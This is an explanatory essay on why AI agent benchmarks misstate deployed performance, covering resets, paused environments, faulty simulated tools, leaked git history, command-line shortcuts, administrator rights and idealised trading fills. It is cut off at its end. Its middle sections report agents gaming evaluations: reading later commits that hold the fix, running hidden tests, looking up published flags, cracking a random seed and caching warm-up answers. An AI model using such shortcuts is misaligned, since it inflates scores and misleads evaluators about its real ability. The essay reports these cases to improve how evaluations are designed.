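Web agents can use resets during the scored run. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* on WebArena and VisualWebArena, which contain working copies of shops, forums and similar sites on the researchers' own servers. VisualWebArena adds tasks that involve images.

At each step of the search, a language model proposes up to five next actions. The program carries them out, and a model rates each page it considers from 0 to 1 according to whether the task looks finished or on track. The search continues from the most promising page, up to a depth of five actions and a total of 20 pages, and then the program commits to the best path. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's "back" button can lose the scroll position and anything typed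 into a form.

With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the rate rose with the amount of search allowed, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a limit of five pages and 37.0% with a limit of 20.

An agent that clicks "place order" on a live shopping site to see what happens next makes a real purchase. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and write that real deployments would have to exclude such actions from the search. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) gives a longer list of irreversible actions, including form submissions, permanent deletions, sent messages and payments.

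One alternative is to predict the result of an action before taking it. In WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, a language model writes a short description of what each candidate click would change. The model then scores the imagined outcomes, and the agent performs only the best action. On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, an agent that acted without planning succeeded 17.6% of the time, WebDreamer 23.6% and tree search 26.2%. Prediction therefore recovered 6.0 of the 8.6 points that tree search had gained. (The remaining difference amounts to about six tasks.)

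Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on live websites because those sites can't be reset. They could run WebDreamer, which raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from one benchmark and from 20.2% to 25.0% on 104 tasks from another. An evaluator choosing an agent for a real shop should therefore compare WebDreamer with the agent that doesn't plan, not with tree search's 26.2%. The benefit depends on how good WebDreamer's predictions are. When a small general-purpose model made them, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, slightly worse than with no planning.

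*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a later system, keeps real backtracking but restricts it. It separates actions that change only the displayed page, such as scrolling, from "destructive" ones that change stored data. The agent tries safe actions first and postpones destructive ones. To go back, it opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page it can reach by address, repeats the few remaining steps, and gives up if the page no longer matches its record. After a destructive action, it discards every earlier page and starts a new search from the current one.

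WebOperator reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o, and about 40% of its successful runs included at least one backtrack. On a set of 155 tasks, adding simple tree search to an agent that already considered several actions at each step lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%, while the full system reached 60.0%. The drop from adding tree search is only five tasks, but it suggests that backtracking helps little without a good rule for when to use it.

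The system checks for destructive actions in two stages. Before an action, it treats links as safe and flags any click on a button, unless the label suggests something harmless such as "back" or "search". Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive, but the false alarms only delay useful actions. After an action, the system inspects the network traffic to see whether the browser sent data that would alter the site. This second check keeps the search consistent, but it comes after any order has gone through. On a live site, a purchase that the first check missed, perhaps because the shop used a link instead of a button, would be more serious than a false alarm.

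### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent. With five free tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

Now suppose that each failure has a 0.2 chance of ending the task for good, perhaps because the agent has deleted the file it was meant to edit. To get another try, the agent must fail without doing irreversible damage, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Its chance of success within five tries is then

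0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴) = 0.64.

So 19 of the 83 percentage points depended on failure being harmless. Extra tries cannot make up the difference, because with the 0.2 risk the agent's chance of success never rises above 0.3/0.44, or 68%. Without that risk, unlimited tries would make eventual success certain.

*No Reset* (2026) reports the average success rate together with pass@K, the share of tasks solved in at least one of K runs, and pass^K, the share solved in all K. For the agent above, with free tries, the average is 30%, pass@5 is 83%, and pass^5 is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The average suits a company whose agent processes each refund once. Pass^K is closer to what a company needs if the same request must succeed every day of the week. The 83% figure describes a deployment where failed attempts have no consequences and someone can recognise the successful one.

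These figures assume that every task is equally hard. If the agent always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70, all three measures are 30%, and repeated attempts add nothing. Real agents fall between these two cases. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent that completes a desktop task once may fail on an identical second run. They attribute this to random variation, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's behaviour. A wide gap between pass@K and pass^K suggests that the agent can do many tasks that it can't do reliably.

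Recognising which attempt succeeded is also difficult. Koh and colleagues also tried running whole attempts and letting the model choose the best, but success levelled off at 30% after about seven runs. On a live site, this method is riskier than tree search because the agent has to finish each attempt before it can be judged, so seven attempts at booking a flight could produce seven bookings. In the tree search itself, success rose from 37.0% to 43.5% when the benchmark's own grader, which no deployed agent has, replaced the model's judgement of each page.

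Some newer tests restrict resets. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gives a computer-control agent a fixed number of complete trials, each starting from the beginning. The agent cannot restore a state from the middle of a trial to test another action. *LEAF* (2026) does not reset a robot's scene during an attempt, so a dropped object stays on the floor until the robot picks it up. *No Reset* goes further and runs tasks in sequence without cleaning up between them. It then subtracts the score for independent runs from the score for the sequence. A negative result shows how much the agent gains from starting each task afresh.

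### Resets that deployment also has

Software work is often reversible. Koh and colleagues name programming and Excel as settings where search may be easier, because the agent can always undo or reset its actions. Version control records every saved change to the code, so a programmer who uses it can return to yesterday's version with one command. Many companies can also take a snapshot of a database, or do a dry run, in which a program lists the changes it would make without making them.

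A coding agent can try five fixes in a private copy of the code, run the tests on each and submit the best one. A human programmer might work the same way, so removing the agent's resets would make the evaluation less realistic. The agent must still choose using the tests it will have in deployment, not the benchmark's hidden ones, and the repeated runs still cost money and take time.

A reset fully undoes an action only if the snapshot covers everything the action affects. Restoring a database brings back a deleted customer record but doesn't recall the email that the deletion triggered. An agent may therefore be able to undo its code edits but not the effects of releasing that code to customers. An evaluation that restores the entire simulated company after each mistake treats both the edits and the release as reversible.

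### Environments that wait while the agent thinks

A simulator can also pause while an agent thinks. The best-known argument about an agent's speed concerned the opposite advantage, acting faster than people can. In matches that Google's DeepMind published in January 2019, its agent AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II by five games to nil each. Human players see one part of the map at a time through a movable camera and give commands with a mouse and keyboard, whereas AlphaStar could read everything visible to its side across the whole map at once. It acted less often on average than a professional, but critics objected that during battles it issued bursts of precise commands that no person could match.

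A version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera lost the live game that followed, although it had also trained for less time. For later matches against the public, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It still reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, so its strength did not depend entirely on the earlier advantages.

Agents built on language models are usually slow, but most tests don't show this. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) calls the assumption that the environment will wait unrealistic and warns of safety hazards where timing matters.

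*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running the same games paused and live. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. In the live condition, the game continues under the agent's last command until a new one arrives. In one live game of Snake, the agent decided to turn left, which was safe when it looked at the board. The agent took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already gone one square further and the turn killed it.

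They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model built for quick decisions that took about half a second. Averaged over the six types of game, GPT-6.1-sol scored 43.9 and Jev 28.3 with the game paused. Running the games live reversed their order, cutting GPT-6.1-sol's score by 97% to 1.5 and Jev's by 52% to 13.5. The comparison covers only ten test tasks per game, but GPT-6.1-sol did worse live in all six types.

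An evaluator can charge for thinking time without running the test in real time. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, let the simulator advance after each decision by

F = ⌈t × FPS⌉

frames, where t is the time the agent spent thinking, in seconds, FPS is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. River, one of the games in RealtimeBench, runs at 60 frames per second. GPT-6.1-sol's median response there took 9.3 seconds, which comes to 558 frames. Jev's took 0.35 seconds, or 21 frames.

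Whether the pause matters depends on the deployment. An online form will usually wait a minute while an agent thinks, so a test copy that pauses during that time is fairly accurate. But conditions keep changing while a robot crossing a road or an agent placing orders in a moving market decides what to do. Speed alone is not enough, since no model Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 16.6 in the live games without further help.

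Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games, so live play did not have to wait for it. The model analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections from saved states with the game paused, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's live score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the slower model during play. As with Go-Explore, the saved states were used only for practice. Pan and colleagues caution that such practice may be impossible where the agent's actions are physical or irreversible.

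## Tools, files and permissions a deployed agent would not have

A simulated phone company or hospital is usually a small database with a set of tools. It rejects only the requests its programmers wrote a check for, so it may accept one that a real system would reject, such as an order for extra data on a suspended phone line. A test can also contain files that no workplace has, such as a later version of the code the agent has to repair. It can also give the agent a terminal or an administrator's password that the deployed agent won't have.

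### From a documented rule to a failed check

Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for tools whose behaviour doesn't match their documentation, which an agent reads before deciding whether to call them. They audited 34 tools that change data, or are documented as doing so, in four benchmarks: τ²-bench (customer service), MedAgentBench (health records), AgentDojo (the security of tool-using agents) and MM-ToolSandbox (tasks that involve images).

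Their method starts with a contract, a file that restates a tool's documentation as clauses a program can test. A person, or a language model working from the documentation, writes the clauses. A clause can state what must be true before the call, what the call should change, what it should leave alone, or which inputs should make a difference. If a clause comes from the documentation, it cites the line, and a validator confirms that the quoted words really appear there. (MedAgentBench was the exception. The researchers read its code by hand.)

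The telecom tool in τ²-bench that added data to a suspended line shows how this works. Its documentation includes the rule "Line status must be Active". The matching clause is true if, before the call, the company's records contain a line with the requested number and the status Active. If the clause is false, the tool should return an error and change nothing. With S for the database before the call and S′ for the database after it, the tool violates the rule when

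the line is not active, and (no error appears, or S′ ≠ S).

To test this, the checker starts a fresh copy of the phone company, saves S, and searches it for a customer and a line that make the clause false. It calls the tool and compares S′ with S. Here it found a customer with a suspended line and ordered 40 gigabytes. No error appeared, the line's extra data rose from 0 to 40 gigabytes, and the account gained a draft bill for $80. The code that should have stopped the sale was still in the file, but someone had commented it out, so the computer skipped it.

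### How the telecom defect reaches the scores

A faulty tool can change a score only if the grader looks at something the tool affected. Bellibatlu and colleagues traced this in three steps. From the failed clause, a program works out which data field the tool should have left alone. It then finds every place in the grading code that reads this field, and finally lists the tasks that use those parts of the grading code. For the data-selling tool, the list had 1,135 of 2,285 tasks. (The 2,285 are all the telecom tasks in the file. The benchmark's own paper evaluates about 114.)

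The defect could matter for anything on the list, but only if the agent tries to buy data for an inactive line and the verdict depends on whether the sale goes through. The researchers had planned to look for this in runs by real agents but had none, so they replayed ten of the benchmark's reference solutions, five for this tool and five for an airline tool that never puts the seats from a cancelled booking back on sale. None of the ten triggered either defect, and none of the 1,120 telecom reference solutions that buy data does so for an inactive line.

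The researchers then made runs that do trigger the telecom defect by taking each of those 1,120 solutions, suspending the line just before the purchase and resuming it just after. With the original tool, the grader gave all 1,120 runs full marks. When they restored the missing check, all 1,120 failed because the sale no longer went through. In a second set of runs, they left the line suspended, and only 312 passed with the original tool. The other 808 failed with either tool because leaving the line suspended violated other conditions of the task.

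The figure of 1,120 counts one run per task, with the actions fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how often real agents sell data to suspended customers. A real agent that got an error could use the simulation's tool for resuming the line, then order the data again. The whole score of these scripted runs depended on the defect, but a capable agent might lose little or nothing if the tool were repaired. Testing this would require running real agents once with the original tool and once with the repaired one.

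### Tools that do less than they report

In total, the audit confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in an evaluator. In most of the other defects, unlike the telecom one, the simulated tool does less than a real one would. In AgentDojo, a banking tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't undo the change, although it always returns a message that the payment has been updated. A car rental tool discards the time at which the rental ends. An invitation tool takes the new member's email address but never sends the email. An agent that uses these tools correctly would usually get more from the real versions, so the simulations are poor, but the agent's actions would still be feasible outside them.

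MedAgentBench is harder to classify because it reports changes to patients' records but never makes them. The software checks only that each request is in a readable format. Half of the 300 tasks require a change, and the grader does not read the record afterwards in any of them. Instead, it checks the transcript for the success message and the expected content of the request. In 60 of these tasks it checks nothing else, and in the other 90 it also checks some real data, but not the change itself.

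MedAgentBench doesn't carry out an agent's requests to change medical records. The paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The paper reports success rates from 0% to 71.33% for 12 models on 150 tasks. These rates measure whether a model can write the right request, but a real records system could reject that request because the agent's account lacks permission or because a doctor has to sign it first. The benchmark has no equivalent of either restriction.

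Can an evaluator rely on a checker like this to find such problems? Not by itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted 51 defects into the real tools, and the checker detected 11 of them. It missed 33, and the remaining 7 runs crashed or gave no usable result. For damaged preconditions, the class that the telecom defect belongs to, it detected 1 of 7. In 29 of the 33 misses a clause did cover the defect, but none of the test calls made the tool behave differently. (Some of those inserted defects may have been harmless.)

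All 25 of the checker's flags on inserted defects were correct, counting tests on a small practice system. It also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look suspicious. People reading the code, not the checker, found seven of the eight published faults, and a simpler scan of the source code found the other. The full checker made its own discovery in a later audit of 12 more AgentDojo tools, where a cancelled calendar event kept appearing in the calendar, contrary to the documentation.

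The researchers give a rate for only one of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data do not behave as documented. The true number could well be higher, given how much the checker misses.

### Later versions of the code

In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, a project's history often contains information the agent shouldn't have. Git, a version control system, stores each saved change as a commit. To build a task, the benchmark's developers take a bug that someone has already fixed and set the code back to the moment before the fix. If they leave the later commits in the task's files, an agent can find the fix there.

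Reading a repository's commit history is a normal way to debug, because it shows when and why a line changed. But if nobody has fixed a bug yet, the history can't contain the fix. CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified logs for agents that had read commits made after the version they were asked to fix. It found that Claude Opus 4 had opened some of these commits, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

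More recent models have gained more from this. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, studied the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. They ran the same models on the files as released and on copies without the later commits. These are some of the results, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model | Later commits present | Later commits removed | Change |
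|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 55.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 |

Removing the later commits directly measures how much each model's score depended on them. For most of the models tested, the change was within the noise (about 1.6 points either way on each score), but for a few it was large enough to change the ranking. Opus 4.6 leads its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 2.9 points with the later commits present and trails it by 3.1 without them. Qwen3-Coder Next falls from just above Opus 4.6 to well below it when the commits are removed. Qwen3-Coder Next's developer had published a score of 44.3%, close to the result without the later commits.

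Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which the agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.3% of all tasks, more than the 3.3 points it lost. The count therefore overstates its dependence on the commit history, apparently because it could have solved some of those tasks anyway. For Opus 4.6, the count was 4.7%, less than the 6.9 points it lost. Here the count understates the dependence, because it leaves out runs in which the agent learned the answer from a neighbouring commit or a message describing the change.

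The wording of the prompt also affects scores. On the released files, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% with its normal prompt and 66.8% when told to inspect the history before editing any file. With the normal prompt and no later commits, it scored 49.7%. Inspecting the history first would be sensible advice in an ordinary programming job, but nearly all of the 15-point gain probably came from commits that wouldn't exist on the job.

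*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same leak in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the set-up code removed later commits from Python projects but not from those in other languages. Some task descriptions also contained the number of the relevant pull request (a proposed change to the code), which helped agents find the fix. The paper compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after a clean-up. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest drops were 8.0 points for Opus 4.7 and 5.0 for Kimi 2.6.

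In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test on bugs in distributed systems, even the folder names revealed the original issue numbers. After its developers removed the later commits and renamed the folders, the number of GPT-5.4's attempts flagged for leakage fell from 102 of 360 to 4.

A blunter remedy is to forbid agents to read any of the commit history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) does this and also blocks web retrieval. Where it can't disable the history commands, it counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This closes the leak, but the resulting score may be too low because agents also lose the older history, which a deployed agent would have and could legitimately use. Deleting only the later commits prevents the infeasible action while keeping the older history available.

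An agent may be able to find the official fix for a bug in its files or online. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the agent's workspace contained readable copies of both the repaired code and the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the hidden tests and confirmed that every file it had changed was identical to the official version. In another task, the identifier contained the hash of the public commit that fixed the bug, and the agent retrieved the finished files from the internet.

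### Published solutions and leftover answers

Cybench, a test of hacking skill, has 40 tasks from past competitions. The agent must break into a system or examine software to find a secret string, called a flag. Because competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, an agent with internet access can look up the flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had succeeded this way, one for o3, and none for the other models it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, looking up newer code helped o3 solve 2 of 498 tasks.

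CAISI also discovered that agents had found a solution string that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file. Real attackers do search configuration files, which sometimes contain passwords, and they look up known software weaknesses. But a company's network has no file containing an evaluation's solution, and nobody has published a walkthrough for breaking into that particular network.

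These numbers are small, and CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases. Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model guessed at a flag on at least one task, and no guess was right. To measure how far a score is inflated, an evaluator should count only the attempts that worked, though the failed ones show which shortcuts a more capable model might try.

The effect can be larger elsewhere. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST adds that an evaluation loses validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no rule it had been given. For example, an agent allowed to search the web may break no rule by finding a walkthrough,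 but its score is still misleading.

Cutting off the internet is an obvious response, but it isn't always practical. CAISI had allowed access so that agents could install the software their tasks required. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, had to grant access for its agents to run on cloud machines, and acknowledges that they could look up reference solutions. (A model may also have memorised a solution during training. That is a separate problem, and blocking the internet does nothing about it.)

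### Predictable randomness and repeated inputs

Some tests generate their problems with a program, and an agent can score well by working out how the program behaves. Shao and colleagues describe three examples, all of which they built as probes while developing HackDetect, a method for auditing agents' logs. The examples therefore show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

The first was a bandit task, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new options against repeating the best one so far. The simulator generated its "random" numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the rest, and the seed was a visible setting. One agent wrote a fixed seed into its code. Another searched about 200,000 candidates for the seed that reproduced the first round, then used it to recover the hidden rewards. It could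 then pick the best option every time, for a perfect score of 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine policy.

An online shop might use a bandit policy to decide which advertisement to show. No seed determines what its customers click on, so a deployed agent would have to learn from their clicks. About 0.6 of the perfect score depended on the seed.

In the second probe, the agent had to write a method for working out which variables in a data set cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. When the agent's method looked for each variable's causes only among the variables listed before it, its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. The method could not rely on this order in a hospital's data set, where the columns are in whatever order someone entered them.

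The third probe measured how quickly a program could distribute work among the parts of a neural network. The test ran the program three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up, so in the timed run it only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds.

Saving answers for reuse, or caching, is a standard technique, and whether it helps in deployment depends on how often the same input returns. If h is the share of inputs that the program has seen before, then

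average time = h × lookup time + (1 − h) × computing time.

Suppose computing an answer takes 5 milliseconds. The test sets h, the share of inputs that are repeats, to 1 and reports 0.009 milliseconds. If 10% of inputs are repeats in deployment, the average is about 4.5 milliseconds, 500 times as long. For a website that receives the same few requests all day, h could be close to 1 and the cache would be a real improvement. A neural network's inputs change constantly, so most of the measured speedup would disappear.

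An available shortcut doesn't always affect the score. Shao and colleagues found that all five timed trials of a sorting task in the AutoLab benchmark used the same numbers. The agent could have exploited this repetition, but it wrote a genuine sorting program. The test needs repair, but the agent's score did not depend on the flaw.

### Desktop tasks solved through a terminal

Even when an agent has the right files, its controls can differ from those it would have in deployment. OSWorld is a benchmark of 361 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The grader inspects only the final state of the machine, so an agent that reaches that state by typing commands into a terminal usually gets the same credit as one that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, which is the ability the benchmark's name suggests it tests.

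Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed every task and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent could replace much of the mouse work with commands and short scripts. In one spreadsheet task, for example, the agent has to fill every blank cell with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a script can edit the file directly. Some of the terminal tasks were designed that way, such as one about how to force a frozen program to quit from the command line.

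Removing the terminal from an agent's list of tools may not stop the agent from using one. Epoch AI saw cases where models without a code tool downloaded software packages for handling spreadsheets, presumably by opening a terminal window on the desktop and typing into it. If the deployed agent will work on a locked-down desktop, the test desktop has to be locked down too.

Epoch AI reported that agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the official OSWorld leaderboard, but those agents differed in many other ways. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *WeaveBench*. They ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld twice, once with only a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots, and once with only terminal commands and code, so that it never saw the screen. It succeeded on 79.1% of tasks without the screen and 77.3% with it, and needed about half as many steps without it (14.3 per task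 against 29.0).

The difference of 1.8 points is only six or seven tasks, so the choice of controls had little effect on this model's overall score. It had more effect within individual applications. The version without a screen scored 15.4 points higher in the image editor GIMP and 8.7 points lower in the word processor. Li and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of OSWorld's own grader, so their figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard. They also note that the judge could miss a correct refusal by the agent with the screen when a task was impossible, so that agent's true score may be slightly higher.

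Neither version could choose between the two kinds of control, though many current agents can. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, reports 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the benchmark's current version, for an agent that combines Claude Opus 5 with both kinds of control. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. The openJiuwen team attributes the gap to the software around the model. To test this, it removed three parts of that software one at a time, and each removal lowered the score by 4 to 7 points on the tasks it tried. The shell (the program that runs typed commands) was available throughout, so these experiments don't show how well the agent would do with only a mouse and keyboard.

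The agent was limited to 100 actions per task, but commands and file edits did not count towards the limit. Only mouse, keyboard and window actions did. One command can replace dozens of clicks, so an agent with a shell can do more within the limit than one without. The same rule applies to other systems of this kind on the leaderboard.

A score on OSWorld therefore means little without a list of the permitted controls. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) allows only actions on the graphical interface, whereas the 79.5% in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) comes from an agent that combines graphical actions with commands. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, has a column for coding actions and separately lists models without them, including Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

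*MyPCBench* (2026) gave six models the same mouse, keyboard and shell on 184 tasks and found that model families relied on the shell to very different degrees. Removing the shell would probably lower some models' scores much more than others', as removing later commits did on SWE-bench Pro.

Some newer benchmarks use tasks selected to test particular controls. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) mainly tests use of the graphical interface, while the tasks in WeaveBench require both the graphical interface and commands. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the WeaveBench tasks with both, but no model passed more than 1.8% with the graphical interface alone or 3.5% with commands alone. Part of the drop with the graphical interface alone occurred because screenshots filled the models' memory before the task was over. Still, a company whose product has only a mouse and keyboard could learn almost nothing from the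 35.1% score.

For other products, a terminal is realistic. A coding assistant that runs on a programmer's own computer will have one, and making it click through menus would only slow it down. A terminal in the evaluation is unrealistic when the deployed agent will work through a remote desktop, as in a call centre, or inside an application that accepts no scripts.

### Administrator rights

Test machines are disposable, so evaluators often give the agent full control of them. The prompts in *HybridCUA* (2026) and *Lost in Recovery* (2026) both include the machine's password, and the latter says it is there in case the agent needs to act as an administrator. The password lets an agent install programs, change system settings and open other users' files. Few employers would give a new employee this much access, let alone an AI agent.

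Two runs from WeaveBench suggest what might happen if an evaluator withheld the password. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to paste a long document into a note-taking program. The machine lacked a suitable clipboard tool, so the agent used administrator rights to install one and scored 0.96. In the other, GPT-5.4 needed a program for recording network traffic, but the test machine blocked installation. After 11 attempts to find or install it, the agent left notes explaining the problem instead of the required screenshots. It scored 0.67, below the pass mark of 0.8.

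## Trades that cost nothing and always go through

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices. At each step, a program gives the strategy the data up to that date, takes its orders, works out a trade price for each one, and updates an imaginary account. Nobody placed these orders at the time, so whoever writes the program has to decide what would have happened to them.

A common choice, to fill every order completely and at once at the closing price, leaves out several frictions that real orders meet:

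- Commission is the fee that a broker or exchange charges for a trade.
- The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept. Someone who buys and immediately sells again loses the whole spread.
- Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price the trader got.
- Market impact is the part of that difference that the order itself causes, because a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers first.
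- Latency is the delay between a decision and the trade, during which the price can move.
- A partial fill occurs when only some of an order goes through, often because the order is large compared with the volume (the number of shares that change hands in that period).

A deployed agent can place the same orders as in the backtest, but it will pay more for them.

Many evaluations score trading agents by the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much the returns vary. For daily returns, the version used here is

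Sharpe = √252 × (average return) / (standard deviation of returns).

A year has about 252 trading days, so multiplying the daily ratio by the square root of 252 converts it into an annual one. The usual definition first subtracts the return on a safe asset. Without that step, an agent that earns 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.79. Fees lower the average return. A late or partial fill can change both the average and the standard deviation, because it changes which assets the account holds on which days.

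### The cost of one order

In the experiment whose first-ranked policy fell to sixth, Xue calculated the price of each order as

price = close × (1 ± [spread/2 + s₀ + κ × q/V + λ × v]),

with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. Here s₀ is a basic slippage of 2 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), q is the number of shares that trade, V is the volume, and κ sets the strength of market impact. The last term charges more on turbulent days: v is the day's high minus its low, divided by the close, and λ is 0.1. The program also charges a commission of 1 basis point and cancels any part of an order above a fixed share of the volume.

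Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at a close of $100, on a day when a million shares change hands and the price ranges over 2%. The default setting has no spread and a κ of 0.15, so

price = 100 × (1 + [0 + 0.0002 + 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02]) = $100.235.

With commission, the purchase costs 24.5 basis points more than the closing price suggests. A later sale under the same conditions costs as much again. These are the costs of that order under three of Xue's six settings, in basis points:

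| Cost | Near-ideal | Default | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Basic slippage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Market impact | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Daily price range | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Commission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, one way | 3 | 24.5 | 36 |
| Total, purchase and sale | 6 | 49 | 72 |

A strategy that gains 0.40% on each purchase and sale before costs keeps about 0.34% under near-ideal execution but loses about 0.09% under the default setting.

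Most of the default cost comes from the daily price range, which adds the same percentage to small and large orders. Market impact grows with order size. For 50,000 shares, the most the default setting allows that day, impact alone would add 0.75% each way. Xue describes these settings as stress tests, not estimates for any real market. A small order in a heavily traded stock would usually cost much less than 0.49% to buy and sell.

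### Why costs change the ranking

Trading costs can change the ranking of strategies as well as lower their scores, because some strategies trade far more than others. Suppose one strategy gains 12% in a year before costs and buys and sells its whole portfolio 20 times, while another gains 9% and does so twice. If each purchase and sale together cost 0.06%, the first strategy earns 10.8% after costs and the second earns 8.9%. At 0.49%, the first earns only 2.2% and the second earns 8.0%.

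Xue tested five policies that used language models and seven conventional ones, such as buy-and-hold, momentum (buying what has recently risen) and choosing holdings at random. Each language model read recent prices and the state of its portfolio, then gave every asset a score from −1 to 1. Shared code then turned these scores into orders. Xue ran every policy on ten price paths in each of three market conditions (calm, volatile and jumpy) under six execution settings, for 2,160 runs of 12 decisions each. Xue used another 302 runs to measure how much the language models' answers vary, bringing the total to 2,462.

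To compare two rankings, Xue used Kendall's τ. If C pairs of policies are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Between the rankings under near-ideal and default execution, τ was 0.82 in the calm market (95% interval 0.48 to 0.94) and 0.21 in the volatile one (0.00 to 0.52). The intervals are wide and overlap slightly. Twelve policies make 66 pairs, so about 6 pairs swapped order in the calm market and 26 in the volatile one.

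In the volatile market, the random policy had a higher Sharpe ratio than all five language models under near-ideal execution, but a lower one under the default setting. Anyone who published only one of these rankings could have confidently drawn a conclusion about whether language models can trade that the other ranking contradicts.

In that comparison, the Sharpe ratios of all seven conventional policies fell, while those of all five language-model policies rose slightly, moving the language models up two to seven places in the ranking. Xue thinks the amount of trading is the likely explanation, as it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro's higher return. But the conventional policies traded only slightly more, completing 18 to 20 orders compared with 15 to 18 for the language models. When Xue compared only policies that traded similar amounts, τ was 0.67 instead of 0.21. This fits the explanation, but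 each of those groups had only four policies.

The language models could also change their later decisions after a partial fill. On a smaller board of nine policies, Xue replayed the decisions from near-ideal execution under the default setting and got a τ of 0.56, compared with 0.44 when the policies decided afresh. Execution alone was therefore enough to change the order. (The prompt never mentioned the execution setting. A deployed agent that knew its fees might trade less.)

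Much of the reordering came from measuring the Sharpe ratio over a short test. When Xue ranked the same policies by total return, τ in the volatile market was 0.70. A standard deviation estimated from 12 returns can change a lot when one order goes through a day late, even if the final balance barely changes. The markets in the main experiment also had only two assets. On a board of 11 policies, τ rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten, and for the seven conventional policies on real prices it was between 0.71 and 0.90. The τ of 0.21 is therefore close to a worst case, and an evaluator with a longer test and more assets should expect less reordering.

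### How much profit depends on ideal fills

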